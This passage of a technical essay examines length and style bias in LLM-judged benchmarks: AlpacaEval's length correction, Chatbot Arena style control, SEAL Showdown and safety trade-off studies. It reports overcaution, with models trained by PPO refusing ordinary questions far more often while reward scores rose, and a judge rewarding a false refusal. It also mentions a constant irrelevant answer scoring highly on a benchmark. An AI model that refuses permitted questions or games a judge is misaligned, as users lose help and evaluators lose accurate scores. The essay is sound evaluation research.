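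The corrected rate still depends on the judge. GPT-4 (0613) scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large, so corrected rates from different judges are not comparable. All three judges still ranked the five tested models in the same order.

### When all the answers are longer

The regression requires both long and short answers from the same model, a condition statisticians call *positivity*. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that AlpacaEval does not check for it. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there is no evidence of how good they would be at the baseline's length.

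The formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose every answer is so much longer than the baseline's that the tanh is close to 1 each time. The length term is then the same for every instruction, and the verdicts reveal only the sum of the model term and φ. If that sum is 0.6, the raw rate is 64.6%, and at least two explanations fit equally well:

| Model term | Length coefficient φ | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
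|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 64.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 64.6% | 64.6% |

More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. The penalty on φ favours the second explanation, so a consistently verbose model may keep much of the credit for its length. A consistently brief model would likewise lose credit for its brevity, which may be one reason GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still score only 41.9% after the correction.

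D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers by GPT-4 Turbo, after which the model's answers were 1,883 characters longer on average and its corrected rate was 7.0 points higher. Another version, trained by a different method, added only 520 characters and gained 5.1 points, but it improved by 7.7 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, compared with 2.5 for the verbose version.

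On a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, however, the gap almost closed, with gains of 6.0 and 5.1 points. The two benchmarks also measure different things, so a model could have legitimate reasons for improving more on one than the other. The correction did not favour every verbose model either, since one whose answers grew by more than 12,000 characters lost 22 points. The objection is sound in principle, but this case is only suggestive evidence for it.

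Anyone with a model's 805 answers can count how many are shorter than the baseline's. If almost none are, the corrected rate is an extrapolation. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting such a model for shorter answers to give the regression a basis for comparison.

### Useful detail disappears with the padding

The coefficient φ is estimated from natural data, so it combines the judge's bias towards length with the value of the extra content. Setting the length term to zero therefore removes both.

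Hu and colleagues argue that much of what the length correction removes is information. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions under several prompts and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Copying an answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, as did filling it with broad, unrelated details. Zheng and colleagues had similarly found early on that repeated lists rarely led GPT-4 to prefer an answer. But asking for comprehensive answers raised the win rate, which suggests that the judge did not reward added length regardless of content.

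They also collected human votes on answers produced with three prompts. One prompt asked for brief answers, one for thorough answers, and a "quality enhancement" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. All win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Answers | Human votes | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
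| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw rate is within about 5 points of the human votes in every row, while the corrected rate is off by 7 to 24 points. People clearly preferred the answers from the quality-enhancement prompt, but by the corrected rate those answers were no better than ordinary ones.

Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the length-controlled rate has inherent problems is too harsh, because all three sets of answers came from the same model, and Dubois and colleagues wanted a score that would not change when someone asks a model for more detail. The corrected rate also estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long, whereas the human raters voted on the answers as written. If the raters also partly rewarded length, agreement with them would not count in a score's favor.

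Still, people preferred the concise answers only 11% of the time, and it seems unlikely that they were responding to length alone. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer answer in only 34% of pairs when a model had lengthened it for the test. A concise answer that omits something the user needs is less helpful, and length control partly hides this, so it can understate a real improvement in helpfulness as well as expose a false one.

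### Matching lengths instead of correcting for them

Hu and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by comparing answers of similar length. For each instruction in their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo wrote five baseline answers, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline in the same range. For the three kinds of answer in the table above, the judge's win rates were within about 1.1 percentage points of the human win rates.

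They then used it to examine *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO lengthened the answers of three Tülu 2 models by about 40%.

| Model | Gain from DPO, AlpacaEval (raw) | Gain from DPO, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Tülu 2 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| Tülu 2 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

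Measured in points, 68% to 84% of the gain remains. On the underlying scale, only about 53% to 67% remains, because the models start from higher win rates against the matched baselines, where a point represents a smaller improvement. On either measure, training improved the answers, but the raw win rate overstated the improvement.

Matching answers by length still leaves some difference, because a 210-word answer and a 390-word answer fall into the same band. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline answers may also get worse when GPT-4 Turbo has to lengthen or shorten them.

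*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raises a more basic problem, that many requests have no correct length. Its example is a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. The paper therefore states a length limit in the instruction itself. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest as usual. The limits were strict, each set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded them in almost half of cases and won 29% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded them in 10% and won 38.5%. This method makes brevity part of the task, so nobody has to estimate afterwards how much length affected the judge's choice, but it also tests a model's ability to count words.

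### Other features of style

AlpacaEval's correction controls only for length. According to the project page, when only one of the two answers had a list, the first version's GPT-4 judge chose that answer 69% of the time, compared with 61% for people. If a model starts to use more lists, its corrected win rate still includes the benefit, except for any part that comes from the extra words.

The same is true of caveats and apologies. If a model adds a 20-word disclaimer to some of its answers, the correction adjusts for the added length, but any credit or penalty the judge gives for sounding cautious ends up mostly in the model term, where it looks like quality. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers could add other features to the regression in the same way as length.

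The same irrelevant answer given to every prompt has also scored highly on the benchmark, so a high win rate alone does not prove that the answers were good.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval no longer shows which models are strongest. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the project's code as 27 December 2024. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's reference page, gives the same date for the latest official leaderboard and notes that the leaderboard includes none of the frontier models released in 2026.

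Researchers still use the benchmark to compare training methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, follows the official procedure and reports both the raw and the corrected rate. Keeping the old judge and baseline makes new results comparable with earlier ones, but it also gives developers a fixed target. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RAINBOW PO*, raised the corrected rate of Llama 3 8B from 22.9% to 51.7%, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 50%. The 8-billion-parameter model had probably not become as capable as GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained several versions of the same model, and the best closed only 45% of the gap with GPT-4 Turbo on MixEval-Hard.

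Zhao and colleagues' results also show why a paper should report both rates. They compared two training methods, CPO and KTO, on the same Llama model. CPO produced longer answers (2,155 characters on average, against 1,876) and led by 1.7 points on the raw rate, which is within the margin of error. After the length correction, KTO led by 3.7 points. The order also reversed with Llama 3 70B as the judge. A reader given only one of the rates would not have known that the ranking depended on the length correction.

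## Correcting for style: style control in Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval's correction estimates the effect of length on one judge. *Style control*, which LMSYS introduced in August 2024, corrects for several style features in a single regression. LMSYS built it for Chatbot Arena, a voting site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor casts it before seeing the models' names. The votes come from people, so style control corrects for human preferences about style. Its results aren't evidence about any model judge, though researchers can fit the same regression to a judge's verdicts.

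### The regression

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each model has a strength θ, and the chance that A beats B depends on θ_A − θ_B. To find the strengths, LMSYS runs a logistic regression with one row for each vote and one column for each model. The column for the model on the left contains +1, the column for the model on the right contains −1, and the rest contain 0. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses. If *pᵢ* is the predicted chance that the left model wins vote *i*, the fitted strengths are the ones that minimise

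$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[Y_i \log p_i + (1-Y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Style control adds a column for each style feature:

$$p_i = \text{logistic}\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + w_3 z_3 + w_4 z_4\big)$$

The four *z* terms describe how the two answers differ in length, headings, list items and bold phrases. LMSYS measures length in tokens, which are words and word fragments, and counts the other three from the markdown. The coefficients *w* measure how much each difference affects the vote. The ranking uses only θ, which estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

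Each *z* starts from a relative difference:

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

where *f* is the length or count. LMSYS divides by the sum because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Between 500 and 520 tokens the relative difference is about 0.02, and between 20 and 40 it is 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term would treat the two cases identically. The drawback is that any count compared with zero gives the maximum value of 1, so one heading against none scores the same as ten against none.

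The following pair is invented, but the coefficients are those LMSYS published. LMSYS does not define "normalise", so here it is taken to mean dividing by the standard deviation over all votes, which is assumed to be 0.25 for length and 0.5 for the other features.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Relative difference | *z* | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 200 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.249 | 0.498 |
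| List items | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Headings | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Bold phrases | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The contributions add up to 0.541. If the two models are equally strong, A wins logistic(0.541), or 63%, of such votes. If A is weaker by 0.3, it wins 56%, compared with 43% if the answers had the same style.

The style coefficients come mostly from comparing votes on the same two models. If A beats B more often on requests where A's answer was unusually long, the fit attributes some of A's success to length. All models share these coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. The correction still applies to a model that always writes long answers, because votes on other models help to determine the coefficient. But this assumes that extra length is worth the same for every model. A model that pads its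 answers and a model that adds useful examples lose the same amount for the same difference in length.

### What changed in August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with length, with markdown, and with both.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

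Length has the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while the coefficients for the three markdown features add up to only 0.074. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 Elo points and wins 56% of votes between equally strong models.

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression. Answers with more list items also tend to be longer, so without length in the regression, the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. The same could happen with any other feature that the regression leaves out.

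The next table shows each model's rank under the different corrections. Several models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them, so a move of one or two places may reflect a very small change in score.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
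| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Of the models that had shared sixth place, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell furthest. Claude 3 Opus rose six places. It rose more under the markdown correction than under the length correction, even though length has the larger coefficient, because how far a model moves depends on its own style as well as on the coefficient. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change. On the harder requests that LMSYS ranks separately, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 4th to 3rd, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

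### Tone, emoji and the current leaderboard

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the style controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from "very negative" (angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (enthusiastic and cheerful).

| Feature | With length and markdown | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
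| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Visitors favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones, but the length coefficient was more than five times as large as any tone coefficient. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

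Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, but that figure overstates the effect of tone because it doesn't adjust for which models wrote the very positive answers or how long those answers were. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some visitors had asked the models to insult them and voted for the ones that did it well.

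The tone labels may also capture some refusals. The classifier's instructions describe a negative tone as "slightly dismissive", which could fit a curt refusal, and an answer full of formal disclaimers might count as neutral. If so, the coefficients for those tones partly reflect visitors' dislike of refusals.

In early 2025, the leaderboard showed the style-controlled rank in a second column. In a copy on Hugging Face, a preview of Grok-3 ranks first without the correction and third with it. Style control now appears to be the default for ordinary text conversations. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* implies this by reporting that the uncorrected ranking became the default for web search because style had different effects there. No entry up to 26 October 2026 announces a change for text. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from April to July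 2025 and found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar leaderboard inside its own chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the application occasionally shows a user two answers, one from the model they were already using and one from another model. The leaderboard's regression controls for differences in token count, markdown elements and loading time, and for any advantage or disadvantage a model has from already being in the conversation.

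Longer answers won more often here too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The table shows how each correction changed the ranks of selected models.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
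| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote long answers and dropped when Scale AI corrected for length. OpenAI's o3 gained most from the markdown correction because it often returned plain text through the interface Scale AI used. Correcting for markdown seems reasonable, since a developer could fix the formatting without improving the model's knowledge or reasoning.

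Loading time is harder to interpret. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale AI suggests they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that reasons for longer may also give a better answer. In Scale AI's data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult requests. Correcting for loading time could therefore remove some of the benefit of thinking from the scores, along with any irrational preference for waiting.

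### Objections to style control

The loading-time problem is an example of a more general objection, which is that the data are observational. LMSYS accepts this objection and gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control removes credit for the value of the extra content along with the reward for length.

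If people reward length itself and longer answers usually contain more, the raw score is too high for a verbose model and the corrected score is too low, so a fair score lies between them. But if people dislike padding, as they seemed to in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the raw score is already too low and the correction lowers it further. LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate the effect of length itself from that of content.

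Another objection is that form can be part of quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a correction for lists removes the credit for that. Arena wrote in July 2026 that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do", and that the deeper worry is that style hides errors. To look for errors directly, Arena extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, has search agents estimate whether each claim is true, and compares the average estimates for the two answers. An optional ranking gives this comparison a weight of 25% and human votes 75%. Most of the models that visitors liked best lose points as the weight on factuality rises.

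Under this approach, an answer that refuses or stays vague can tie or win on factuality, but never lose. If only one answer makes claims that Arena can check, the comparison counts as a tie when those claims are mostly true and as a loss for that answer when they are mostly false. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (Arena, 2026) acknowledges that the easiest way to avoid errors is to make no claims, and Arena relies on the human votes to penalise unhelpful answers. A harmlessness score has the same weakness and also needs to be combined with something that penalises unhelpful answers.

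The regression can't correct for features it leaves out. Before April 2025, the Arena regression ignored tone, so a model kept any advantage it gained from sounding cheerful. Arena can add a feature once someone suspects that it matters. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. It added a term for each bias. These two corrections are easier to defend than a correction for length, because an answer's position on the screen can't be part of its quality.

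### Fitting the regression to a judge

A researcher can apply style control to a model judge by refitting the regression with the judge's verdicts in place of the visitors' votes. AlpacaEval's length correction is a regression of this kind. The same substitution works for any benchmark in which a model judge compares answers, such as Arena-Hard, which uses difficult requests from Chatbot Arena.

The style coefficients for a judge have to be estimated from that judge's own verdicts. In Pasch's study of Arena votes, extra length helped an answer most with Llama 3 70B, less with users, and least with GPT-4o. A length correction based on the users' votes would remove nearly twice as much as it should from GPT-4o's verdicts and only about four-fifths of the effect from Llama's.

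The regression may also need extra terms when the judge is a language model. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, so a regression could include a term for answers written by the judge's own model family. In a before-and-after comparison, both answers usually come from the same family, so this term would cancel out.

Sample size limits how many features a safety paper can control for. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1 that is unrelated to the others, the standard error of its coefficient is about 2/√*n* when both answers are about equally likely to win, where *n* is the number of comparisons. With 500 comparisons this is 0.09, small enough to detect a coefficient of 0.249 for length but too large to detect one of 0.03 for lists. Detecting the smaller coefficient at two standard errors would take about 18,000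 comparisons. The Arena regression can include features with small effects because it has so many votes, but a safety paper with a few hundred prompts can't simply copy its list of features.

### AlpacaEval's yardstick also rewarded length

Style control also affects how to interpret AlpacaEval's main validation result, that correcting for length brought its ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Dubois and colleagues made that comparison about five months before LMSYS introduced style control, so the Arena ranking they used still reflected visitors' preference for length.

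It is odd that removing the effect of length should bring a judge closer to people who reward it. Suppose one model leads another by *d* on content and by *L* on length, that visitors add *h* to the score for each unit of length, and that the judge adds *j*:

| Ranking | Lead | Difference from Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena without style control | *d* + *hL* | 0 |
| Judge, raw | *d* + *jL* | (*j* − *h*)*L* |
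| Judge, corrected for length | *d* | −*hL* |

If both *h* and *j* are positive, the correction brings the score closer to Arena only if *j* is more than twice *h*. For example, with *h* = 0.25 and *j* = 0.4, the correction increases the error from 0.15*L* to 0.25*L*, even though it works as intended.

In the first version of AlpacaEval, the judge's preference for longer answers was only about 1.3 times as strong as people's on the log-odds scale, and in Pasch's data GPT-4o's preference was weaker than users'. Neither result suggests that judges reward length twice as strongly as people. A more likely explanation is that some models on the leaderboard had learned to write at a length that GPT-4 judges favored but that mattered little to Arena visitors, and the correction removed that advantage. Chance may also have contributed to the increase, which was not quite statistically significant.

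Closer agreement with uncorrected votes can't show that a correction has removed the right amount of length bias, because a judge that reproduced those votes perfectly would also reproduce Arena visitors' preference for longer answers. The style-controlled ranking is a better, though imperfect, standard for a score meant to ignore length. Since April 2026, Arena has published the history of its text leaderboard both with and without style control, so a benchmark's developers can report how well their scores correlate with each version. Neither correlation is a check on harmlessness scores, because visitors vote for the answer they prefer overall and rarely choose a refusal.

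### Adding caveats, hedges and refusals

LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusals as a possible style feature but did not include them. The later additions by Chen and colleagues and the controls in SEAL Showdown don't count caveats, hedges or refusals either. The closest published analysis is Pasch's regression on disclaimers and refusals, which did not produce a corrected ranking or count hedges.

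Adding the features is easy. If *c* is the number of caveats in an answer, *h* the number of hedges, and *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the regression becomes

$$p = \text{logistic}\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \text{length and markdown terms} + w_c (c_A - c_B) + w_h (h_A - h_B) + w_r (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

Plain differences work better here than relative ones, which would treat one caveat and five caveats the same when the other answer has none. Because length is also in the regression, *w_c* estimates the effect of a caveat compared with the same number of ordinary words. To study a joint gain, a researcher has to fit the regression separately to the helpfulness and harmlessness verdicts, since *w_c* could be positive in one and negative in the other.

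The coefficients are much harder to interpret. If the trained model adds exactly one caveat to every answer and the original model never adds any, *c_A* − *c_B* is always 1. The verdicts can then be used to estimate only the sum of *w_c* and the difference in strength, as with a model whose answers are always longer than AlpacaEval's baseline. Including other models that use caveats less predictably would help separate the two, because all the models share the same *w_c*.

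Even a precise estimate may be an average of opposite effects. Suppose that a fifth of caveats are useful warnings that each add 0.6 to the score, and the rest are empty disclaimers that each subtract 0.15:

$$0.2 \times 0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0$$

The coefficient is zero, so the correction has no effect, although the judge responds to both useful warnings and empty disclaimers. A classifier would have to tell the two apart, which depends on the question and the reader as well as on the words.

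A model may hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong, in which case the coefficient *w_h* would include a deserved penalty for errors as well as any dislike of uncertain wording. EMBER avoided this by adding hedges to answers whose correctness the researchers already knew. A regression on natural answers would need a separate measure of correctness.

The correction should probably not include refusals. A corrected score would estimate how the two models would compare if they refused equally often, but nobody has seen the answers a model would have given instead of refusing. Safety training is also meant to change which requests a model refuses. If the new model refuses a dangerous request that the old one answered, correcting the harmlessness score for refusals would remove a real improvement. Reporting the refusal rate separately for harmful and harmless requests is more informative.

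A researcher could test the caveat and hedge terms without collecting new votes. LMArena released 140,000 conversations in July 2025, with the full text, the votes and the counts needed for style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software, released in December 2025, accepts extra features and includes a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard. The researcher would still need a reliable way to label caveats and hedges, and a judge's verdicts on the same pairs of answers.

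## How a change of style can look like a joint gain

Even if no single style feature raises both scores, several together can produce a joint gain without better content.

### A worked case

The style regression extends easily to two scores. The log-odds of a win, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equals the difference in underlying score in the Bradley–Terry formula. For each score, it can be split into content, length and caveats:

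$$\ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H} = Q_H + a_H L + b_H C \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S} = Q_S + a_S L + b_S C$$

*p_H* is the chance that the judge finds the trained model's answer more helpful than the original model's, and *p_S* is the chance that the judge finds it safer. *Q* is the difference in content, *L* the difference in length and *C* the difference in the number of caveats. *L* and *C* are the same in both equations because both comparisons use the same two answers, but the coefficients *a* and *b* can differ.

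In this invented case, training made the answers slightly less useful and no safer. It also lengthened them by 0.5 on AlpacaEval's length scale (about 0.55 standard deviations) and added one caveat to each.

| Score | Content | Length | Caveat | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 52.5% |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 59.9% |

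Both win rates are above 50%, so a paper could report a joint gain. However, this judge marks caveats down slightly on helpfulness, and the extra length raises that score by more than the caveats lower it.

The apparent result depends on which features the researcher corrects for. To correct for a feature, set its term to zero:

| Correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
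| None | 52.5% | 59.9% | Joint gain |
| Length only | 42.6% | 59.9% | Trade-off |
| Caveats only | 55.0% | 50.0% | More helpful, equally safe |
| Both | 45.0% | 50.0% | Less helpful, equally safe |

Only the last row describes the content correctly. Correcting for length alone, as AlpacaEval does, makes the joint gain look like a trade-off in which the model became safer but less helpful. In fact it became less helpful and no safer. The table also treats the true coefficients as known, but a regression without a caveat term would not recover them exactly.

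The choice of questions can make the illusion stronger. Researchers often measure helpfulness on ordinary questions and harmlessness on risky ones. If the model adds caveats only to answers to risky questions, they don't lower its helpfulness win rate, which rises to 55.0%, while its harmlessness win rate stays at 59.9%. But if only 30% of the risky answers gain a caveat, the harmlessness win rate is just 53%.

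The length coefficient of 0.8 is realistic for a judge that strongly prefers long answers. But Pasch's estimate for GPT-4o is about 0.23 per standard deviation on this scale, which would put the helpfulness win rate at 45.7% and remove the joint gain. Nobody has measured the +0.4 effect assumed for a caveat. The apology that also claimed to refuse had an effect of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on the three GPT-4 judges, assuming the two answers were otherwise equally likely to win. The example is therefore more plausible for apologies of that kind than for ordinary disclaimers.

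Style can also hide a real gain. If training improves the content by 0.2 but shortens the answers by 0.5, the same judge gives a helpfulness win rate of 45.0%, so the improvement looks like a loss.

### Why training might produce these features

A developer doesn't have to intend any of this. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF trains one reward model, *r*, for helpfulness and another, the cost model *c*, for harm. It then trains the chat model to raise *r* while keeping the average of *c* below a limit. In practice it maximises

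$$r - \lambda c$$

where the weight λ rises when the answers are too harmful on average. Suppose the two reward models have the same biases as the judge in the worked case, so that a caveat lowers *r* by 0.1 and *c* by 0.4. Adding the caveat then changes the objective by 0.4λ − 0.1, which is positive whenever λ exceeds 0.25. Extra length raises *r* at no cost in *c*. Training therefore favours longer answers with more caveats, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

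*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) solves the same problem with two trained models instead of three. It reports a state-of-the-art trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human preferences for each, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. It also proves bounds on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible reward and exceed the limit on harm.

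The proof does not rule out gains that come from style. Du and colleagues define the true reward and cost as the functions that best explain annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. If annotators prefer longer answers, or think that a disclaimer makes an answer safer, the true functions include those preferences, so a model that satisfies them meets the guarantee.

### One score for everything

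Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared chat models trained on preferences labelled by a very small model (125 million parameters) with chat models trained on human labels. GPT-4 gave each answer a single overall score from 1 to 10, with instructions to rate its "harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail". The win rate was close to 50% for all five chat models, which Tao and Li take as evidence that the small model's labels work as well as human ones.

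A single score, like the overall GPT-5.1 verdict in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, can't establish a joint gain or show what changed. If a judge weighted the two scores in the worked case equally, the trained model would win 56.2% of comparisons, although its content alone would win only 47.5%. Naming level of detail as a criterion also encourages the judge to favor longer answers.

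A win rate near 50% is weak evidence that two models are equal. Tao and Li used 100 prompts, so chance alone could move each result by about 10 points in either direction. Their main evidence comes from a separate reward model. They don't report a correction for length or a human comparison of the finished models.

Another of their tests shows how unstable a judge can be when two answers are close. They took 100 pairs on which the small model and the human annotators disagreed, and asked GPT-4 ten times about each pair which answer was more helpful and less harmful. On average, 66% of the ten verdicts agreed with the majority, compared with about 62% for ten coin flips. On pairs where the small model and the annotators agreed, the figure was 84%.

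GPT-4 showed almost no stable preference on many of the close pairs. Noise like this pulls a win rate towards 50% and can hide real differences.

### Two scores in one reply

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately but asks the judge for both scores in one reply. The method trains one model towards a preference and another away from it, then subtracts the second model's weights from the first's. Adding the difference to a base model makes it more helpful or more harmless, and a user can adjust how strongly each preference applies without retraining.

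GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Its prompt described a helpful response as "clear, concise" and included the instruction that an answer can be harmless without being helpful. Both instructions should reduce the problem, since the first discourages rewarding padding and the second encourages the judge to score the two qualities separately. The judge also saw a reference answer that GPT-4o had written with a 200-word limit. For dangerous requests, this reference was a polite refusal with constructive guidance where possible, so answers in the same style may have had an advantage.

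The researchers also ran a blinded human test in which computer science and engineering students ranked answers from four methods. Each of the ten question sets had five questions about helpfulness and five about harmlessness. The table compares the win rates from these rankings with GPT-4o's grades for the Llama 3.1 8B versions. The last column shows how strongly each model tended to refuse ordinary TruthfulQA questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

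| Method | GPT-4o: helpful | GPT-4o: harmless | People: helpful | People: harmless | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 77.5% | 52.2% | 0.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 31.8% | 55.0% | 0.21 |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 38.4% | 58.6% | 0.19 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 52.3% | 34.1% | 0.07 |

The researchers conclude that the human results mostly match GPT-4o's, and the two do match for the researchers' own method. Both people and GPT-4o found it the most helpful of the four methods and slightly less harmless than Safe RLHF and Reward Soup, which merges models trained separately on each reward.

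GPT-4o and the students rated Reward Soup differently against BFPO, a variant of DPO with a safety ranking built into its objective. GPT-4o scored Reward Soup higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is a joint gain, while the students rated it safer but less helpful, which is a trade-off. GPT-4o put the two methods in the same order on both scores for all three base models in the study, so the disagreement doesn't depend on which model's answers the students saw.

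This is the clearest case in these papers where a judge's scores show a joint gain and people's do not. It doesn't prove that style was the cause. The students answered only about 50 helpfulness questions, and an average grade can favour a different method from a win rate, for example if one method gives a few terrible answers. Refusals may explain the difference, since Reward Soup refused ordinary questions more than BFPO did, and Pasch found that GPT-4o penalises ethical refusals less than users do.

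One of the study's examples fits this explanation. A user asks how to make an ex-partner regret a break-up, and the model replies that trying to do so is "unethical and illegal" and could lead to criminal charges. GPT-4o rated this answer favorably and people did not. The answer is also false, so a judge that rewards it is overlooking an error as well as an excess of caution. In another example, GPT-4o accepted a one-word answer, "Auckland", that people found too short. In this case, length seems to have affected GPT-4o's judgment less than people's.

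The paper also reports a joint gain in reward-model scores that came with a large rise in refusals. The researchers replaced DPO in their method with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model directly on reward scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the helpfulness reward rose from 2.00 to 2.47 and the harmlessness reward from 3.25 to 5.93, but the refusal score on ordinary questions also rose, from 0.10 to 0.70. Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern, while Mistral 7B gained on harmlessness and lost on helpfulness.

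Judged only by the two rewards, PPO improved both Llama models, but both rewards could rise while a model became much less useful outside the test set. Someone with an ordinary factual question would probably not see an improvement. The rewards and the refusal scores come from different sets of questions, so the reward models may never have scored the needless refusals. The refusal score also counts disclaimers as evidence of refusal, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the model declined exactly 70% of the questions.

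### Aligner: the most detailed reply to the suspicion

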